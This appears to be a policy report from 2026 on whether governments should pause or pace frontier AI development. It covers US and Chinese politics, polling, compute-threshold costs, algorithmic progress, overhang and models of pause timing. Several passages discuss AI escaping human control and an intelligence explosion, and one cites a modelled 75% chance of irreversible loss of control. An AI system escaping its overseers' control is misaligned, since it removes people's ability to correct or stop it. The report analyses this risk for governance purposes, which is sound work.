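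Support for a complete halt comes mainly from outside the companies. Around the time of Amodei's essay, more than 60 organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, but they have no control over its development. In Congress, Sanders was pushing by September to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which goes well beyond the data-centre bill he announced in March.

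Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains why some people who would accept pacing reject a pause. He argues that pausing and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments speed up when security is adequate and slow down when institutions cannot cope. But he also thinks nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring.

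A vague proposal can attract people who would disagree about any specific version of it. Some of the support for pacing will probably disappear when Congress has to specify a number of days or a limit on compute. Much remains undecided in Amodei's November outline for a law, which lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies and governments are likely to fight hardest over the last two, which would restrict the speed of development, whereas the first three would mostly make it easier to inspect.

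### Washington

Trump rejected the call for a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". A day later he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

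Trump had held this position since at least the spring. In May he cancelled the signing of an executive order on frontier models because he disliked the text. He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead (Fortune, 2026). By early June he had signed a version without ceremony, which the administration presented as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The September accord was also voluntary, and on the day he signed it, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

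Trump therefore disputes both the danger and the wisdom of slowing down. Expert consensus might weaken his doubts about the danger, but it would not answer his point about China. He argues that winning the race would help to deal with the risks. Someone who believes that could think catastrophe highly probable and still oppose a moratorium. Persuading them would require evidence that a moratorium could bind China as well, or that winning would not make AI safe.

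Congress was under more pressure to act. Less than two months before the midterm elections, some members were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session to deal with AI. But *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress in mid-September as divided and inactive on AI regulation. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to stop the construction of AI data centres therefore had little chance of passing, and Trump would almost certainly veto it if it did.

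The bill's halt to data centres could still gain support from people who have no opinion on whether AI might escape human control, because many people oppose data centres for other reasons. Superville and Tang report that Americans from both parties worry about farmland, water supplies and rising electricity bills, that many communities are trying to block construction, and that politicians of both parties are distancing themselves from the projects.

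That support may also be easier to lose. According to Trump, the company leaders he met on 29 September agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. These measures would do nothing about the danger of advanced AI, but they might satisfy residents who mainly object to higher electricity bills. Trump expected data centres to become "very popular" as a result. A coalition of people with different reasons can pass a moratorium, as the whaling vote showed, but opponents can split it by addressing some of those reasons separately.

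Public Citizen and other non-profits went to court instead of Congress. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court could grant the request without waiting for experts to agree or for Trump to change his mind. But it could not stop Chinese developers, and the case gives company leaders a reason to say less in public about the dangers.

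Congress could also make such action harder. Some proposals for a federal AI law include pre-emption, which would stop states from making their own rules on the same subject. Broad pre-emption might block stricter state laws or weaken cases based on existing ones. Amodei wants any federal safety law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but disagrees with much of the rest of the essay.

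### Beijing

China responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Its commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry treated one executive's essay as American policy, although Trump had already rejected the essay's main proposal.

The essay gave China a specific reason to object. Besides asking for a slowdown, Amodei urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, interviewed three Chinese researchers who criticised this combination. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American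 lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

These objections are to the terms and to who is proposing them, rather than to limits on AI in general, so they do not prove that China would refuse an agreement on equal terms. A government newspaper is also a poor guide to what officials might accept in private. But Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having the kind of second thoughts that American companies were having.

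Amodei's two demands fit together from an American point of view, because if the United States can slow down only by as much as it is ahead, restricting China's chips gives it more time for safety work. From a Chinese point of view, the same restrictions make an agreement less attractive, because a country that agrees to limit its pace of development while it is behind may stay behind. Amodei still made both demands in November, asking for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supported three American bills on chip controls.

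The two governments have agreed on one small measure. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which Amodei welcomed as a hotline for reporting them. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, and it would give officials some practice discussing AI. But it restricts nothing, so it falls short of even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list.

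Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further. Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." He fears that an agreement would give away the American lead, while Chinese critics are wary because they suspect it would preserve that lead.

### The American public

Most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". At least half of each party, age group and gender chose "too fast". Only about 35% of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey preferred slower progress, though the questions differed and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the surveys.

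The answers are better evidence of support for pacing than for a moratorium. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may want safety tests, slower progress, a ban, or only protection for their job. The figures also don't measure what people would give up. A respondent who favors slower progress might change their mind on hearing that it could delay a medical treatment or let China take the lead, or become more determined on hearing that company leaders fear losing control. An American poll is also not evidence of what people in China want.

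Many people have ordinary reasons for wanting AI to slow down. josefely writes that many of his acquaintances know little about arguments over AI safety but support a slowdown because of the threat to jobs. Other common concerns include electricity use, inequality, cyberattacks and the concentration of political power. Voters with any of these worries might support the same law, but they would disagree about when to end it. Someone worried about jobs would want protection for workers and would not be satisfied by proof that a model was under control.

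### What moved opinion in 2026

Concern grew inside the companies before the public paid much attention. The Hugging Face attack alarmed even Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of faster AI development. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. The employees' statement and Pachocki's warning also came before the events of mid-September.

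On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. The post announcing his resignation had 172 million views and about 800,000 likes (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei's essay and the other company heads' endorsements came four days after he resigned. The resignation brought the issue to far more people, and it may have affected when the companies spoke out, but some of their leading researchers had already reached similar conclusions.

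There was still no expert consensus about the danger. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Amodei argued in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". They could both want slower progress, because a modest slowdown sacrifices little by waiting, and still disagree about a halt.

The shift therefore resembles the one before the 2014 pause in funding for virus research, which also followed accidents rather than expert agreement. But in 2026 a visible incident, warnings from insiders and public worry led only to a voluntary accord and a hotline, because the American president opposed anything stronger and had no research grants to withhold.

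The effects of these events on public opinion are hard to separate. The October poll came after all of them, and a single poll cannot measure how many people changed their minds. Local disputes over data centres and worries about jobs were also drawing attention to AI, and an election was approaching. Some of the concern could fade if several months pass without another serious incident.

Garekar thought major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents. Leicht expects governments to attempt some form of pacing soon, as faster progress or further accidents frighten policymakers. He warns that if nobody has worked out the rules and enforcement by then, governments will adopt a flawed version. Waiting for an incident might produce the political support needed, but it would leave governments little time to design a restriction or negotiate it with China.

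## Why later controls may have to be more intrusive

A government can easily change a technology while it is young, but nobody can tell yet which of its effects will matter. By the time the harm is obvious, so many jobs, habits and other machines depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

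The lack of early knowledge is close to what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Dependence is a problem with AI too, since a hospital that has reorganised its work around AI will not want to give it up. Supporters of an early moratorium also point out that training a model of a given capability gets cheaper every year, so more people can afford to do it. A training cap meant to keep that capability out of reach then has to be lowered, and a lower cap applies to more people, who are harder to find.

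### How a falling cap reaches more people

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 32 H100 chips running at their theoretical best could perform in about a year. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by two-thirds every year, then after five years a capability that first required 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹, which a single H100 could perform in seven weeks. An agency that began by watching large groups of chips would have to start looking for individual ones.

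*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists as an advantage of a high threshold that regulators can target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. This advantage shrinks as the threshold falls, and it can shrink even if the threshold stays fixed, because developers keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising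 it makes sense if only the most advanced models are dangerous, but the threshold has to fall if the danger lies in a fixed capability.

### What a billion-dollar model would cost later

How soon this happens depends on how fast the price of a capability falls. Let K₀ be the cost of training a model with some fixed capability today. Let a be the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed each year, and h the factor by which the price of compute falls each year. (If h is 1.35, a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute as it did a year earlier.) After t years the cost is

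K(t) = K₀/(a·h)^t.

Suppose the model costs $1 billion today, a is 3 and h is 1.35. The cost then falls by a factor of 4.05 every year, to about $0.9 million after five years and $14,000 after eight. If a is only 1.5, the cost falls to about $29 million after five years and $3.5 million after eight.

The newest estimates of both factors are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 for a, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. For h, Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

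| Yearly factors | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 8 years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, h = 1.35 | $29 million | $3.5 million | 9.8 years |
| a = 3, h = 1.35 | $0.9 million | $14,000 | 4.9 years |
| a = 2, h = 1.49 | $4.3 million | $160,000 | 6.3 years |
| a = 10, h = 1.49 | $1,400 | less than $1 | 2.6 years |

The last row shows that the formula fails if extended too far. Training a capable model for less than a dollar is absurd, because even a very efficient method has to process a great deal of data. A factor of 10 might hold for two or three years, but not for eight.

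If the model costs $1 billion to build, only the largest technology companies, a few well-financed AI companies and rich governments can build it. At $29 million, hundreds of companies and most states could. At around $4 million, so could a mid-sized company, a group of universities or a successful ransomware gang, and at $0.9 million, a start-up with its first investor could. At $14,000, one person with some savings could build it, and at $1,400, a student could. An inspector can visit every builder in the billion-dollar group, but to stop a person with $14,000, the authorities would have to know what individuals do with their own computers.

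The formula makes this look somewhat too easy, because it counts only the final training run. A developer also needs skilled staff, data and compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies trying to catch up with the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on their final runs. Most people who could afford to build a dangerous model would not want to. But a moratorium intended to prevent a catastrophe has to stop the few who do, and they become harder to identify as training becomes more affordable.

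### Why the estimates differ

The value of 3 for *a* is based on a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6.

Higher figures come from recent models and a narrower question. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some model has reached it. This is the rate that matters for the timing argument, since a cap on a known capability has to stop later developers from reaching it. The method is to choose a score on a set of tests, find the models that reached it with the least compute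 at each date, and draw a line through them. Across these lines, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of nearly 60. One pair of Chinese models makes the trend easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute.

The estimates vary widely, though. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the full version of the study, the line for one score fell by a factor of 2 a year and the line for another by a factor of 30,000. A few unusual models can determine a line's slope, and developers may have trained later models to do well on these tests. The study's overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic who thought the method unreliable still predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following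 year for one set of test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a similar method and found a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400, but considered the approach too unreliable for its main result. A value of 3 is now probably too low for catch-up, and the evidence is not enough to tell whether the right value is 5 or 50.

The price of compute is better known but changes unevenly. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's next generation of chips arrived. Rental prices can rise while chips improve. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40% by early 2026. Late that year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rental rates were falling.

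Governments can influence h by denying people better chips, but this gains little time while methods keep improving. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that by 2027 a developer restricted to older chips might pay ten times as much for training. Algorithmic progress would offset that extra cost in about two years if a is 3, and in one year if a is 10.

### Why the largest developers stay ahead

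Cheaper training also helps the leading companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. The performance effect is that every developer can get better performance for the same money. In the paper's example of falling cost, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, close to the 4.05 in the first calculation above.

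They imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a capability that none of them can yet afford. Better methods and chips make it affordable first for the large company, then for the smaller one, and finally for the individual. By then the large company has much more advanced capabilities. In practice the leaders' budgets also grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of investment in computing hardware at about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, so a developer whose budget stays the same falls further behind even as its models improve.

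The followers can reduce the compute they need, but probably not by enough to catch up with the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways companies in their position might make up for a tenfold gap, which are inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Leaders can also invent and copy, and they have more compute for experiments. Training on the leaders' outputs helps the followers more, but Epoch AI expects it to shrink the gap severalfold without closing it.

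This limits the timing argument. If new dangers appear first in the models of a few large companies, governments can keep discovering them by watching those companies, however cheap older capabilities become. Pilz and colleagues think such oversight would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Controls have to widen only for capabilities that remain dangerous after the leading companies have better models. Skill at cyberattacks may not remain dangerous, because a stronger model could find and repair software flaws before a weaker one exploits them. Defense is harder in biology, since even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one. A system that nobody can control would also be dangerous no matter who built it.

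A moratorium could weaken the leaders' protective role. Pilz and colleagues find that where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, the leaders stop gaining and everyone else catches up. A legal cap on frontier models would create such a ceiling. The longer it lasted, the smaller the leaders' advantage would be, and the less anyone could rely on their models for defence. A government that capped frontier models would therefore have more reason to control the followers too, even if it had acted early.

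### Stopping in 2027 or in 2029

A separate calculation also supports acting early, but it measures how much delay a halt would gain rather than how many people it would affect. It uses a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, that predicts when AI will reach certain milestones (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). One milestone is the "automated coder", which the group defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

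In a 2026 forum discussion of Sanders's plan to stop data centre construction, one of the model's developers calculated what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing. The calculation used the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

| Compute growth stops | Automated coder arrives | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
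| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The two years of waiting matter so much because a halt to growth leaves existing chips running. At the time of the calculation, compute for experiments was growing about threefold a year, and the developer expected this to slow to twofold by 2030. After two more years of growth, researchers would have four to nine times as much compute and be much nearer the milestone. A halt in 2027 would have longer to slow them down. About 70% of the expected growth in research effort came from extra compute, and the loss of that growth accumulates each year.

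The 2029 halt is less futile than it looks from the automated-coder dates. Adding the last two columns gives a superintelligence date of around 2035 instead of mid-2031, a delay of nearly four years. The 2027 halt would delay superintelligence by about thirteen years.

The rule is the same in both cases and applies to the same kinds of companies. Acting late gains less time, but that alone does not make the rule more intrusive. Late action could lead to harsher controls only if a government in 2029 still wanted the longer delay that early action would have gained. Stopping growth would no longer be enough, and the government would have to consider switching off existing chips or banning research. This could happen even if no ordinary person could afford to train a dangerous model.

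About three months after the model's release, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the new forecast is right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come only about a year and a half before the milestone. That is much closer to the calculation's late halt (about fourteen months before) than to its early one (more than three years before), so it might gain a few years instead of a decade. The calculation also assumes that compute stops growing everywhere, which an American law alone could not achieve.

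### Whether better methods need large computers

The factor *a* may vary and may benefit some developers more than others, although the cost formula treats it as a constant that benefits all of them equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend extended to 10²³ FLOP, it would be over 20,000 times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls methods like this scale-dependent, because the amount they save depends on the size of the training run.

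If most progress is of this kind, small developers gain much less from it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better methods may have produced only a twentyfold improvement, or about 1.35-fold a year. That is less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over a decade. The person with $14,000 would have to wait considerably longer than the formula suggests.

The experiments are weak evidence for such a reassuring conclusion. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. They also left out later stages of training and did not test better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for much of the recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. Under a strict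 cap, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well with little compute, and nobody knows how many of these exist.

Finding new methods may also take a lot of compute, even when using them does not. Researchers have to test an idea at scale to learn whether it works there, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence, so slower growth in compute also slows the search for better methods. If compute grows as OpenAI projects, the model forecasts that AI able to do month-long tasks reliably will arrive seven years later than past trends suggest. But the model assumes that AI cannot rapidly improve itself through software alone, a possibility that worries many supporters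 of a moratorium.

Dependence on compute therefore makes acting early less urgent, because small groups are less likely to train dangerous models soon regardless of what governments do. But it also makes an early limit on compute more useful, because the limit would reduce *a* and keep training expensive for longer.

Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, could undo some of this. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute. Most proposed moratoria would let existing models keep running, so developers could go on distilling them. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on a mathematics competition where R1 itself scored about 80%, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad abilities. Distillation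 would help small developers approach the capabilities of the best existing models but would do much less to help them surpass those models.

### Whether governments can slow the research

A government cannot recall a better method once it has spread, so a later moratorium cannot undo the progress made before it. Suppose h is 1.35 and a moratorium would cut a from 3 to 1.5. If the moratorium starts today, the billion-dollar model costs $3.5 million after eight years. If it starts after five years of unrestricted progress, the same model costs about $110,000 in the eighth year, one thirty-second as much, and extending the moratorium does not close that gap.

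Companies already slow the spread of methods for their own reasons. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that methods now spread mainly when people change employers, information leaks, or others have the same idea. Methods can still spread quickly in these ways. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Secrecy may delay followers by months, but an early moratorium would need to keep methods from spreading for years.

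Governments could try to restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, also includes attempts to slow algorithmic progress. But a research ban is among the most intrusive controls anyone has proposed, and it would apply from the start of the moratorium. Without one, algorithmic progress would make an early moratorium's training cap obsolete, and governments might have to extend controls to small computers sooner.

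Limiting the compute available for experiments is a middle option. It doesn't require anyone to judge which ideas people may pursue, and large experiments run on machines that inspectors would already be monitoring. How well it works depends on whether good ideas need large tests. AI systems that do research might also make better use of a fixed supply of compute than people have.

### Improvements outside the model

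Developers can also make AI more capable without training a new model, and a cap on training wouldn't apply to these improvements. They can give an existing model better instructions, divide work among several copies, check its answers automatically, or write software that lets it use a computer. Suppose a model solves a programming problem half the time and a reliable test can detect correct solutions. If its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of five will succeed about 97% of the time.

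These gains can be large. In a 2023 estimate listed by Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues found that a single improvement made after the main stage of training usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The gains can overlap, and the easiest ones may come first. Still, a cap that looked safe when a legislature adopted it could become unsafe as people learned to use existing models better.

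The software involved is often small enough to send by email, so inspectors would have little chance of finding it. Running many copies or attempts does take compute, which gives governments some influence, but doing so is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better methods accounting for a factor of about 3. A cautious government would therefore set its cap well below the level it considers dangerous. A wider margin would affect more developers from the first day, which weakens the claim that an early moratorium can be light.

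### Whether the early window has closed

It is mostly too late for a moratorium to contain capabilities that already exist. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these models have been only about four months behind the best closed models on average. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released one that rivalled leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A person who downloads a model does not pay for its training, so the cost formula no longer matters, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A moratorium could prevent the next release, but stopping people from using models they already have would mean searching private computers.

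Some specialised capabilities take so little compute to train that no workable limit on compute would cover them, however early it was imposed. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a single H100 chip running at its theoretical peak could do in just over a day. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so there are no weights to download. The companies closest to it still train their models in very large data centres, and Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Inspectors still have few places to watch if superintelligence requires more compute than today's frontier models. But if it requires only better methods on chips that companies already own, the chance to rely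 on inspecting a few sites may be disappearing or already gone. Kokotajlo's shorter forecast is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

A government that wanted to use the remaining time would have to choose a cap without knowing which of these is true. A cap set too high would not prevent superintelligence, and a very low one would immediately restrict the universities and small companies that an early moratorium was supposed to spare.

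## The case for a later moratorium

Someone can accept that advanced AI may be very dangerous and still want governments to wait before they halt its development. On this view, a halt does the most good shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have systems worth studying and legislators know what to forbid. A halt today would use up political support, delay cures and economic growth, and perhaps end with a sudden jump in capability.

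### Overhang

If governments banned training stronger models for five years, manufacturers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. The unused chips and methods that build up during a ban are called an overhang. Developers could use all of them at once when the ban ended.

The trends that make development cheaper also determine the size of the jump. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.35 a year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, a developer with an unchanged budget could train its first model after the ban with the equivalent of about 1,100 times the compute used for its last one. If the ban slowed the improvement in methods to a factor of 1.5 a year, the figure would be about 34. Without a ban, AI would have advanced at least as far, but in smaller steps, and each new model would have given safety researchers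 something to study and everyone else time to adapt. The jump is dangerous because it would compress that progress into months.

The jump could be larger under an agreement that lets compute grow. In the AI 2040 plan, the American and Chinese governments hold back AI software from about 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year without the added compute would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

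Such jumps have been rare in other technologies. A forum study from late 2023 looked for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 trends (mostly in cost and output) and from 21 case studies. To count as a jump, growth had to follow an outside event that interrupted a steady trend, and it had to be fast enough to catch up with the old trend. The growth also had to come from an input that had kept improving during the interruption, as chips would during a ban on training.

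Only the land speed record came close. It rose until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and the record rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but the causes were difficulties in the technologies themselves.

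The author suggests that governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with stricter rules, that investors and skilled workers leave a field after a ban, and that chipmakers have less reason to improve their chips if AI companies buy fewer. The last two reasons are weaker for a training cap that leaves existing models running, because companies would still need chips to serve their customers. Fast cars also mattered little to the economy or the military, whereas the largest companies and two rival governments would be waiting to resume work on AI. The study gives good reason not to assume a jump after every halt, but AI is more likely than most technologies to be an exception.

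Even if a jump is possible, a halt may add little to it. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) points out that while developers are still increasing their spending on training, they can already leap ahead by spending more. Continuing development now makes later progress smoother only if dangerous AI arrives after spending has reached its limit. If it arrives before then, continuing mainly makes it arrive sooner. Investment in AI hardware is still growing rapidly, so developers do not seem to have reached the limit.

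Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a fast catch-up could even reduce the risk. Gan models the period between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Part of the risk grows with each month that a capable model is in use, and the rest grows with each gain in capability from training stronger models.

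In Gan's analysis, if a company pauses for 12 months at the start while its compute keeps growing, it later passes through the most dangerous capability levels faster. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because the company waits with a dangerous model in use. However, Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, which people who worry about overhang would deny.

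Governments could stop chips from piling up by capping their production. When the cap ended, manufacturers would need time to build new factories, so compute would grow gradually. Methods would still improve during the cap. If they became 3 times as efficient each year, five years of progress would be worth a 243-fold increase in compute. The real figure would probably be lower, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. A production cap would therefore prevent most of the hardware overhang and reduce, but not eliminate, the overhang of methods. It would also leave fewer chips for ordinary users of AI and for safety research.

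Kokotajlo would rather keep the chips and make the build-up reversible. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the rival would hold kill switches that could destroy the computing capacity built since the agreement began, if the agreement failed. A government preparing to break the agreement would have a strong reason to disable the switches first, so the remedy depends on how well inspections protect them.

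### When safety research is most productive

Researchers can learn more about a dangerous system when the systems they study closely resemble it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but before its developers deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work, rather than studying only weaker systems and guessing which design will matter.

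In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year before AGI. Once AGI exists, it cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for three and a half months, then by 25% over the next year, before the easy problems run out. At these rates, research in the first three and a half months reduces the risk by about 30%, as much as seven years of research before AGI. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

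AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) also argues that extra time is worth more at a late stage, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help with alignment. It opposes fixed limits on research compute partly because most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still relatively weak.

The argument for waiting was stronger in 2023, when researchers had less to learn from models. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Anyone who opposed a pause in 2023 only because there was too little to study should now be more open to one. Gloor thought even in 2023 that the critical period might already have begun, and asked people who wanted to wait which signs they were waiting for.

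Gan tests the claim by moving a 12-month pause to different dates within the 18-month period. During the pause, the company uses the compute it would have spent making AI more capable on safety research instead. Waiting may help in the model because stronger AI could make safety research more productive, and because later research has less time to become outdated.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
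|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both advantages are present, and then it gains about three percentage points. An early pause protects all the development that follows, and it happens while the company's model is still fairly safe. By about month 17, this kind of pause would add more danger than it removed.

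A government that also wanted to limit the risk in each month might have to act later. If productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, a 12-month pause can keep the risk below about 14% a month only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, because the lessons of an earlier pause would have faded before the most dangerous models arrived. No starting date meets a stricter limit of about 5% a month.

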